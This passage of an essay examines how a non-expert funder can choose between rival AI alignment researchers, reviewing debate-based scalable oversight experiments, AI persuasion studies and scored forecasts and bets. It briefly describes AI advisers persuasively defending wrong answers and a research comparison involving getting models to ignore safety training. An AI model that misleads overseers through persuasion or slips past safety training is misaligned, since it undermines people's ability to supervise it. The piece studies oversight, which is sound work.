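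One of Levy's footnotes may matter more to funders. He allows there that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding the answer from scratch, because a novice can build on what the experts agree about, including which questions matter most. The dispute about proofs of safety seems well suited to this. Both sides can agree that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and that its value depends on how well the model matches the part of the world it describes. So the donor can ask for evidence that the proposal's model matches the DNA synthesiser, and pay an engineer with no stake in either agenda to assess it, without having to form an opinion about formal verification in general.

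Levy would say that hiring the engineer only extends the donor's existing trust in engineers, which is true but seems less damaging than he suggests. In his hardest cases, the two sides trust entirely different institutions, so any referee acceptable to one is suspect to the other. Alignment researchers with rival agendas often trust some of the same people. Both sides may accept a competent mathematician's verdict on whether a proof is valid, or an independent programmer's verdict on whether a tool works. When they do, the donor can rely on a referee both sides accept. The method fails on questions that no outsider is competent to judge, such as how a superintelligent system would behave, which is the most important question for several agendas.

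### What remains to be measured

Much of this disagreement is about facts that philosophers cannot establish by argument. Suppose a novice thinks Ann and Ben are equally likely to be the better expert, then sees Ann answer every objection and Ben answer none. How much this should change the novice's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often this pattern occurs when Ann is the better expert divided by how often it occurs when Ben is. If it occurs in 60 per cent of debates where Ann is better and 40 per cent of debates where Ben is, the ratio is 1.5 and the novice should now be 60 per cent confident that Ann is better. If coaching makes the pattern equally common in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the novice's confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

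These numbers are invented, but the philosophers' positions imply different real values. Goldman must think the ratio is above 1, at least when the novice ignores polish. Grundmann must think it is close to 1. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to do better than genuine experts who lack debating skill, so he should expect the ratio to be below 1 in some public disputes, which would make winning the argument a reason for distrust. Researchers could test this by having novices judge debates on questions whose answers the researchers already know. They could test the other signs in similar ways, but such tests are hardest for questions about future AI, where a donor would most want them.

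The signs also overlap. If a famous laboratory hires a researcher, the researcher's papers will get more attention and citations, and grants may follow. A novice who counts the job, the citations and the grants as three separate reasons for trust is largely counting the laboratory's hiring decision three times. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts* that Goldman gave no details about how to combine his sources of evidence. Any rule for combining them would need data on how often they occur together as well as how accurate each one is.

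Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo wrote in 2023 that there was still no systematic empirical account of how novices choose the experts they trust. Research on how people judge messages suggests that they use rough versions of Goldman's criteria, such as past performance and majority opinion, but also depart from them in regular ways that vary with culture and social group. Novices also differ in ability. A grant officer with a mathematics degree and a month to decide may be able to use signs that would mislead a reporter with an afternoon, so the results of an experiment on one might not apply to the other.

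## Experiments in which non-experts judge arguments and findings

Goldman, Grundmann and Levy disagree about whether a novice who hears two experts argue can tell which one to believe. AI researchers have been testing something close to this while studying debate as a way to supervise AI systems. The experimenters choose a question whose answer they know. One debater defends the right answer, another defends a wrong one, and a judge who knows less than either debater picks between them. A judge who guesses will be right about half the time.

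### The early null result

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Professional writers read each story, wrote a short argument for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, and picked out quotations to support it. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story, too little time to read it. In some rounds they had only the story, in others they also had the quotations for both answers, and in others they had the quotations and the arguments.

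With the story alone, the judges were right 63 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Quotations raised this to between 72 and 74 per cent. When the researchers added the arguments, accuracy was between 68 and 72 per cent, so the arguments did not help and may have done slight harm. In a survey afterwards, almost a quarter of the judges who replied said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignore them.

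The two writers had worked separately and did not answer each other, so neither could show the dialectical superiority that Goldman had in mind. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges had done well in a pilot and had up to five minutes for each decision. They were right 74.8 per cent of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8 per cent when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments. None of the differences was statistically significant.

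### Judges who cannot see the source

The next experiment, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), had a much better result. It used questions from the same collection, and 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. This time the judges never saw the story. They could question the debaters and prolong the debate for a small penalty, and the debaters could show them short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

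Judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates. When judges instead talked to a lone adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, they were right 74 per cent of the time. The difference was only just significant. If a judge with no idea of the answer beforehand picks the right side 84 per cent of the time, the judge's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 84 to 16, or a little over 5. That is much higher than the ratio of about 1 we would expect if Grundmann's doubts were right.

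In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and used 21 trained human judges. The judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with a lone adviser and 88 per cent with a debate. They could also tell fairly well when they knew the answer. In debates where they could not intervene, they were at least 75 per cent confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and they got 94 per cent of those right.

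### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit when the earlier experiments had not. Their debates could last as long as the judge wanted, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not look at the story.

Later results count against the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues found that judges who could ask questions did no better than judges who read a fixed transcript. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant change when debates were cut from three rounds to one, although the judges were language models and people might react differently. The most likely remaining explanation is access to the story. The judges in the early experiments could search the text and were already right about three-quarters of the time, so the debaters had little to add.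 In the later experiments, the debaters were the judge's only source of information.

The early experiments also used a comparison that was harder to beat. They compared quotations and arguments with quotations alone, while Michael and colleagues compared a debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time. The quotations may have helped judges more than the arguments did in the successful experiments too. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of the additional tests by Khan and colleagues, quotations alone led to better judgements than quotations with arguments.

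But quotations alone are not enough. The lone human advisers in the New York experiment quoted slightly more of the story per round than the debaters did, yet their judges did worse. In about half of the mistakes judges made with a lone adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge never got them to reveal the key passage. An opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it. The main benefit of debate for a novice seems to be that someone who knows the material wants to find whatever the other side left out.

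A donor's problem is different, because the donor can download alignment researchers' many papers but lacks the skill to judge them. Kenton and colleagues tested the effects of lacking information and of lacking skill on nine sets of questions. A strong language model played both debaters, and several models served as judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than when answering alone. When everyone could see the whole question and the judge was less able than the debaters, as in mathematics, science and logic, the debate helped little or not at all. Of the two judges that best represented this situation, one did slightly better with a debate and the other showed no reliable difference. The weakest judge did better without a debate.

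The researchers read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and in many cases the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. In those cases, the judge saw the kind of reply that Goldman's novice looks for but could not tell that it was a good one.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Many donors already have opinions about AI, unlike most people asked about an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. The debaters were language models with access to reference sources, and each judge gave an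 answer before and after the debate.

Debates raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a lone adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Sceptics and mainstream judges each gained about seven points from a debate, which suggests that people with strong opinions may still listen to opposing arguments.

The sceptics are a weaker test than they seem, however. Before the debates they were right 62.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for the mainstream judges, so their general outlook had hardly affected their answers to these questions. Sceptics did better after a debate (69.0 per cent) than after a lone adviser (64.3 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was large among mainstream judges, mostly because lone advisers misled them. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer,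 mainstream judges who had begun with the right one changed sides about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for sceptics.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, designed their experiment so that judges' existing opinions would be relevant to the claims they judged. They wrote claims about ten scientific and technical subjects and chose judges so that about half had a mistaken general belief about the subject of their claim. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also be wrong about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Each of the 507 participants judged one claim, and the debaters were copies of a strong language model.

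Among judges who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant improvement. Among those who heard a lone adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The gain from debate is large, but accuracy started below the level of guessing and did not end far above it. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and 92 people tossing coins would score at least 57.6 per cent about one time in eleven. The researchers also wrote the claims themselves and did not have specialists check them. The experiment is decent evidence that a debate can weaken a mistaken opinion, but relying on the verdict of a judge like this would be rash. If the 57.6 per cent is accurate, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

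Combining several judges' answers worked better. When the researchers pooled people's separate answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. People in discussion groups were right 63.0 per cent of the time after reading the debate and 62.2 per cent after discussing it, so discussion did not improve accuracy. A foundation with several grant officers could easily collect separate answers by having each officer write down a verdict before they meet.

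The same team also tested language models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The large models beat the human judges even before reading the debates, probably because the facts were already in their training data. For a settled question, a donor may therefore get a more reliable answer by asking a good model than by hearing both sides, but this doesn't help with questions that nobody has settled.

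Panels of AI judges had an additional problem when all the members were copies of one model, so a donor who asks the same chatbot seven times does not get the equivalent of seven judges' opinions. When members of these panels disagreed after the debate, minority members with the right answer gave it up more often than minority members with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, the reverse happened.

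### Persuasive advisers

Donors often hear from one side at a time, since grant proposals are written by the people who want the grant. Khan and colleagues tested how more persuasive arguments affect an AI judge that hears either a lone adviser or a debate. They had models generate many versions of each argument and gave the judge the ones most likely to convince. More persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate when it heard a lone adviser, but more accurate when it heard a debate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill.

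People show a similar pattern. In the New York experiment, skilled human advisers defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4, which was then poor at lying convincingly.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to almost 77,000 people about political issues, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Participants heard no opposing side, and they could hardly have checked so many claims during a conversation.

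A long technical proposal could affect a donor in the same way. Each additional result makes the case look stronger, but the donor can check hardly any of the results. As a precaution, the donor could send the proposal to a researcher from a rival agenda and read the reply before forming an opinion.

Adding an opponent can also make judges less accurate. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the lone adviser which side to take, but real experts usually argue for what they believe, and they may usually be right. Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that defended the answer it thought correct, and it was right on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type. Judges who heard only this adviser tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Judges who also heard an opponent were much better at noticing the adviser's mistakes, but they rejected some of its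 correct answers, much as balanced news coverage can lead people to doubt a settled question. On questions about a hidden text, where the adviser was right most often, judges did better overall without the opponent.

Whether to invite a reply depends on how reliable the adviser is. Someone asking a structural engineer about a bridge may do better to just take the advice. No alignment agenda warrants that much trust, and when two teams contradict each other about the facts, at least one is wrong, so a donor choosing between them has more to gain from hearing the replies.

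### Telling strong findings from weak ones

Donors also have to decide which research results to take seriously. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, tested whether outsiders can do this. They asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology which of 27 well-known findings had held up when other scientists repeated the study. Participants were right 59 per cent of the time when given only a plain description of the study, and 67 per cent when also told how strong the original evidence was.

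Laypeople were right 59 per cent of the time, about as often as the judges who read debates about supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose to 67 per cent when they were given a short statement about the statistics. This improvement is more useful to a donor, because an independent statistician could supply such a statement for an alignment paper too. The 59 per cent might not carry over to alignment research. Laypeople can use their experience of how people behave to guess whether a surprising claim about behaviour is true, but nobody has comparable experience of what goes on inside a language model.

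Even specialists may struggle to predict which ideas in their own field will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether 25 human experts and a language model could tell which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had scored better on a set of benchmarks. One pair, for example, might be two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers had trained the language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a search tool for papers. On questions about language processing, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time and beat the experts by a large margin, so the experts cannot have done much better than guessing.

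This result should worry anyone who relies on researchers' hunches, because the experts were working in their own area, the results already existed, and each question had only two possible answers. However, both ideas had made it into a conference paper, so the obviously hopeless ones had presumably been filtered out, and the experts had only descriptions to work from. A researcher who has spent months on a method may know more about its prospects. But predicting that an agenda will succeed over ten years is much bolder than any of these predictions, and there is little reason to think a researcher's confidence in it is more reliable.

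The trained system did better on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, getting 77 per cent right. General-purpose models did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool, though the researchers' example, OpenAI's o3, is now an old model. More recently, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took a similar approach with much smaller models and comparisons from public leaderboards. One aim is to shortlist promising ideas before anyone runs the experiments.

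A funder could use such a tool to choose between two ways of detecting a hidden goal in a model, if the task had an accepted benchmark. It would be much less suitable for choosing between agendas. These systems learn from ideas that have benchmark scores, and work on training methods produces many such ideas while agent foundations produces almost none. A good benchmark score also doesn't show how far the result applies to much more capable AI, which proponents of different agendas disagree about.

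### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. The researchers needed the answers to score the judges, but in the most successful experiments the debaters also had the answers, or at least the text that contained them. A debate can only bring out what at least one debater knows.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates in which a weak AI judge grades a stronger model's answers. According to Carro and colleagues, the study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Alignment researchers clearly have this advantage over non-experts on some questions, such as what an interpretability tool detected in an existing model. It is much less clear that they have it on questions about how a superintelligent system would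 behave, because nobody can check their answers yet.

The judges in the story experiments could also trust the quotations, because software had checked them against the text. Khan and colleagues say that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. The nearest equivalent in alignment is a referee whom both teams accept, such as a mathematician who checks a proof. But the referee can check only part of each team's case, and a team can present a sound proof alongside speculation about what it would achieve.

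Long chains of reasoning are even harder to judge. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates, run by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which a debater could defend a wrong answer to a physics problem with an argument of many steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. Michael's team did not find this to be a significant problem with their science-fiction questions, which a few quotations could usually settle. An argument that a design will keep an AI system safe is much more like the physics problems, since it may depend on dozens of assumptions about the system and the world.

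The judges also knew that exactly one of two answers was right, whereas two alignment agendas could both be useful or both fail. Winning a debate is therefore a poor reason to give one team all the money.

Alignment researchers have run into these difficulties themselves. The essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* discusses the fear that if AI systems took over safety research, people would be unable to judge the results. It compares the problem to a 2021 dispute between two prominent researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, about how suddenly AI would overtake people. Many readers could not tell who was right. If research by AI systems is like that, the systems will make reasonable points and "you'll have no idea if these points are correct".

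The essay proposes judging how a system reasons, for example whether it identifies the important uncertainties and revises its conclusions when the evidence changes. People would train it on questions where they have no strong opinions, then check whether it can make accurate forecasts and rediscover results they had withheld from it. One reader objected that the real danger is work whose faults are so subtle that it is hard to distinguish from good work. This seems right about grading the reasoning, since a system could learn to look thoughtful. The objection has less force against the forecasts, because people can check them against what happens.

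*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a judge can check, rather than compete to win the judge's verdict. It presents this as better suited than debate to a judge who is much weaker than the advisers. A donor could ask two human teams to do the same. In the dispute about proofs of safety, an engineer could check some of the points now. Others might concern the next few years, such as whether companies will accept the cost of verified software, and for those each team can write down a dated prediction.

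## Forecasts and bets that have been scored

A dated prediction is useful to a novice because anyone can check it once the date arrives, as with Goldman's eclipse. Predictions about AI are seldom that definite. Experts usually give probabilities, and an expert who gave an event an 8 per cent chance was not necessarily wrong if it happened, since such events should happen about one time in twelve.

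A novice can compare two experts who gave different probabilities for the same event. If Ann said there was a 60 per cent chance of rain on Sunday, Ben said 20 per cent, and it rained, the likelihood ratio is 3 in Ann's favour. A novice who had trusted them equally, at odds of 1 to 1, should now favour Ann at odds of 3 to 1, which is 75 per cent confidence in her. If Sunday had been dry, the odds would have moved to 2 to 1 in Ben's favour, because he gave dry weather an 80 per cent chance and Ann gave it 40 per cent.

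This calculation assumes that one of the two has the right view, so it cannot show that both are poor forecasters. To check for that, the novice needs many forecasts from each to see whether they are well calibrated. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 per cent chance, about a fifth of them happen.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one bet in their dispute about how suddenly AI would overtake people. They bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for very able school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky said at least 16 per cent, and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard,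 and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A donor who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or be 67 per cent confident in him. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been only 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1, because both men thought gold unlikely. The donor would then have been 52 per cent confident in Christiano. Christiano stated these stakes beforehand in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a gold medal, and Christiano would get an eighth of a bit if there was none.

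It is less clear that anyone should double their trust in Yudkowsky. Christiano originally wrote that people who trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. A reader objected that this was far too much and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, moved the advice to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way. He and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for a few hours, so the bet was poor evidence about the general views of AI they had each developed over years.

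Another reader guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent. One commenter did, giving 30 per cent based on "just an intuition". By the same arithmetic, the result favours that commenter over Yudkowsky by 30 to 16, almost as strongly as it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano, yet few donors would let the commenter decide how to spend their alignment budget.

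Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals showed better reliability but no new ability. The contest usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 it had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard, and neither company's model solved it. The other five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and solving those five was just enough for gold. With a more typical set of problems, the same models might have missed gold.

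Christiano had expected this kind of luck to matter, because four contests gave AI four chances at a set of problems that suited it. He therefore also made a sharper prediction, giving AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that, so Christiano can't earn any credit from it.

The bet is still informative despite Epoch AI's argument, which concerns what someone who had followed AI closely until June 2025 could learn in July. Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts more than three years earlier, when a model that could reliably solve medium Olympiad problems would itself have been news. Much of the evidence against Christiano's forecast therefore came before the medals.

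The subject of the bet is a bigger limitation. Christiano described it as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for getting AI to prove theorems. They had looked for a bet closer to their real disagreement. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double within four years at some point before the world ended. But a bet about what happens just before the end of the world is hard to settle in time for anyone to use the answer. Ten independent results like the Olympiad one, all in the same direction, would move even odds to about 1,000 to 1, but the two men found only one such bet.

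### Experts and superforecasters

A tournament can produce many more results than a pair of rivals can. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions about the near and distant future. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

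Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between an average performer and one slightly above average. The difference was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the third percentile of participants. A novice looking for accurate forecasters would therefore have done about equally well by choosing specialists or people with a good general record.

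Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the best and worst groups. A donor would probably gain more from averaging several experts' forecasts than from trying to identify the best expert.

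The results were less even on the AI questions. Models did much better than most people had expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results, and its forecast for Olympiad gold.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
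|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent, so that learning one of them would not have changed either group's forecast for the others. These results all depended on how fast language models improved. A superforecaster who had learned in 2022 that the MATH score would be surprisingly high would surely have raised the forecast for MMLU as well. The experts' combined advantage is therefore not the product of the ratios, which is about 17 to 1 for the three benchmarks (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2) and about 65 to 1 with the Olympiad included.

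The opposite extreme is to assume that whenever the result a group thought least likely occurs, the other two occur as well. The probability of all three is then the probability of the least likely one, which was 21.4 per cent for the experts and 7.2 per cent for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 3. The right ratio is probably between 3 and 17, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how closely the forecasters thought the benchmarks were connected.

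The experts' lead on AI also looks less impressive because their forecasts about clean technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and clean technology. They may understand AI better, or specialists may just tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and AI happened to progress fast enough to make the optimistic forecasts more accurate.

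The most important result for alignment is that the institute found no statistically significant correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about threats to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. A novice who looked to the best short-term forecasters for an opinion about AI catastrophe would therefore have learned very little, because good and bad forecasters had much the same range of opinions.

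This was a fairly weak test. There were only 38 questions, many of them about things that barely changed, and the participants did not differ much in accuracy. The next large set of answers is due in 2030 and could be more informative. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to make the danger of superintelligence widely known, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If it happens, the ratio will be 9 to 1 in favour of the experts. If it doesn't, the ratio will be 99 to 91 in favour of the superforecasters, which would be very weak evidence.

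### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

The institute has since set up a larger and more frequent survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

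In August and September 2025 the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes since 2000. People had solved only one of them since then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another by 2027, a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040.

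AI solved two within about 14 months. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid.

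Although the panel's forecasts look much too low, the answer for 2027 will be no. AI had produced both solutions by the end of 2026, but the panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he read these rules and cut his forecast for 2027 to 2 per cent. He will get an excellent score because he read the rules carefully, while someone who foresaw both proofs but overlooked the two-year rule will get a terrible one.

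The question for 2030 will be more informative if the Clay Institute has accepted one of the solutions by then. The median expert gave this a 20.4 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 20.5 per cent, so the result won't help a novice decide which group to trust, but it will be more useful for comparing individuals. Mayland gave 40 per cent, which would earn a ratio of 2 against the median. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50 per cent and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less, so the first quarter would earn a ratio of at least 5 over the second. A novice who sorted the panel by profession would have missed this split, because computer scientists, economists and policy specialists made largely similar forecasts.

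A novice would also have to read the experts' reasons, since experts with quite different opinions could give the same low number. Some said that AI of the current kind could not do creative mathematics, which turned out to be wrong. Others thought that the two-year rule made an early prize almost impossible, and they may have been right about everything. But the rule does not explain all the low forecasts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. Even if they were allowing two years for checking, their forecast was years too late.

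The panel has also underestimated the speed of AI progress in other forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems and earlier models had together solved 3, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

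In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that people who were asked twice, nine months apart, about AI's impact on society by 2040 expected a somewhat greater impact the second time. Even so, the median expert thought that if AGI came this century, it would come in 2050.

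That last forecast was a prediction about the panel's opinions, because the institute had asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A similar question in the first survey caused confusion. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised its report after a critic showed that the report had misdescribed the question. A journalist who quotes a survey of experts should find out exactly what they were forecasting.

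Over a longer period, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various people's forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had also underestimated progress, found that when company heads promised something in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18. Few people have a stronger motive to exaggerate AI progress than the heads of AI companies, so on this subject a donor who followed Goldman's advice about motives would have relied on less accurate forecasters.

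A consistent error is still useful to a novice, who can correct for it without understanding its cause. If experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, a donor can reasonably assume that their current forecasts are also too slow. That counts against an agenda that needs 15 years of theory before it can protect anyone. The correction could fail if progress slows, and it applies only to the kinds of question on which experts have made this error.

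### Yudkowsky's record

Donors deciding whether to follow one well-known thinker, such as Yudkowsky, have a longer but much less tidy record to examine. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, worried that newcomers were adopting this opinion because of who held it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the level of risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time.

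The case rests on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI surpassing humans, probably in about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small group with modest computing power using a few deep insights to build an AI that could rewrite itself and rapidly transform the world. The dates for the first two predictions have passed. The third has no date, but Garfinkel thinks it has aged badly, because progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

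Garfinkel added some more disputable examples, such as Yudkowsky's reliance on a mathematical argument about rational agents that other researchers later criticised. He complained that Yudkowsky had written about some early mistakes but, as far as Garfinkel knew, had not publicly taken this record into account.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He also admitted that he had not properly read some of the works he discussed, and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something.

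Because Garfinkel selected the predictions, no one can turn the list into a likelihood ratio without knowing how many predictions Garfinkel chose from and how other people did on the same questions. Hanson, for instance, had praised CYC, a project that Garfinkel says now looks like a dead end. But the list still shows that Yudkowsky has been very confident about an imminent technological catastrophe before and was wrong, which is a good reason not to adopt his present confidence on trust.

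Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed in the comments that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but rejected Garfinkel's conclusion. Ngo wrote that on difficult new subjects, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. If donors punish every visible mistake, they will defer to people who say little or who only repeat a cautious average of what others think.

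Ngo also argued that Yudkowsky's influence was better evidence than Garfinkel's examples, since many people in the effective altruism movement, which funds much alignment work, had come to share Yudkowsky's general view. Their agreement is much weaker support than it seems, because many of them had learned about the subject from Yudkowsky and so resemble the followers of Goldman's guru, unless they had looked for faults in his arguments themselves.

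Garfinkel replied that Ngo was answering a different question, because someone can be unusually original without giving unusually good probabilities. By 2022, he argued, his audience already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5 or 99 per cent. Ngo doubted that the exact figures mattered much. He thought that in an area as uncertain as alignment, a probability twice as high as it should be would rarely change a grant decision.

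Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that the differences were often far greater than that. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, a figure Shah attributed to Yudkowsky, then work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, it matters in one out of two. A funder's choice between AI and biosecurity could easily depend on whose estimate they used.

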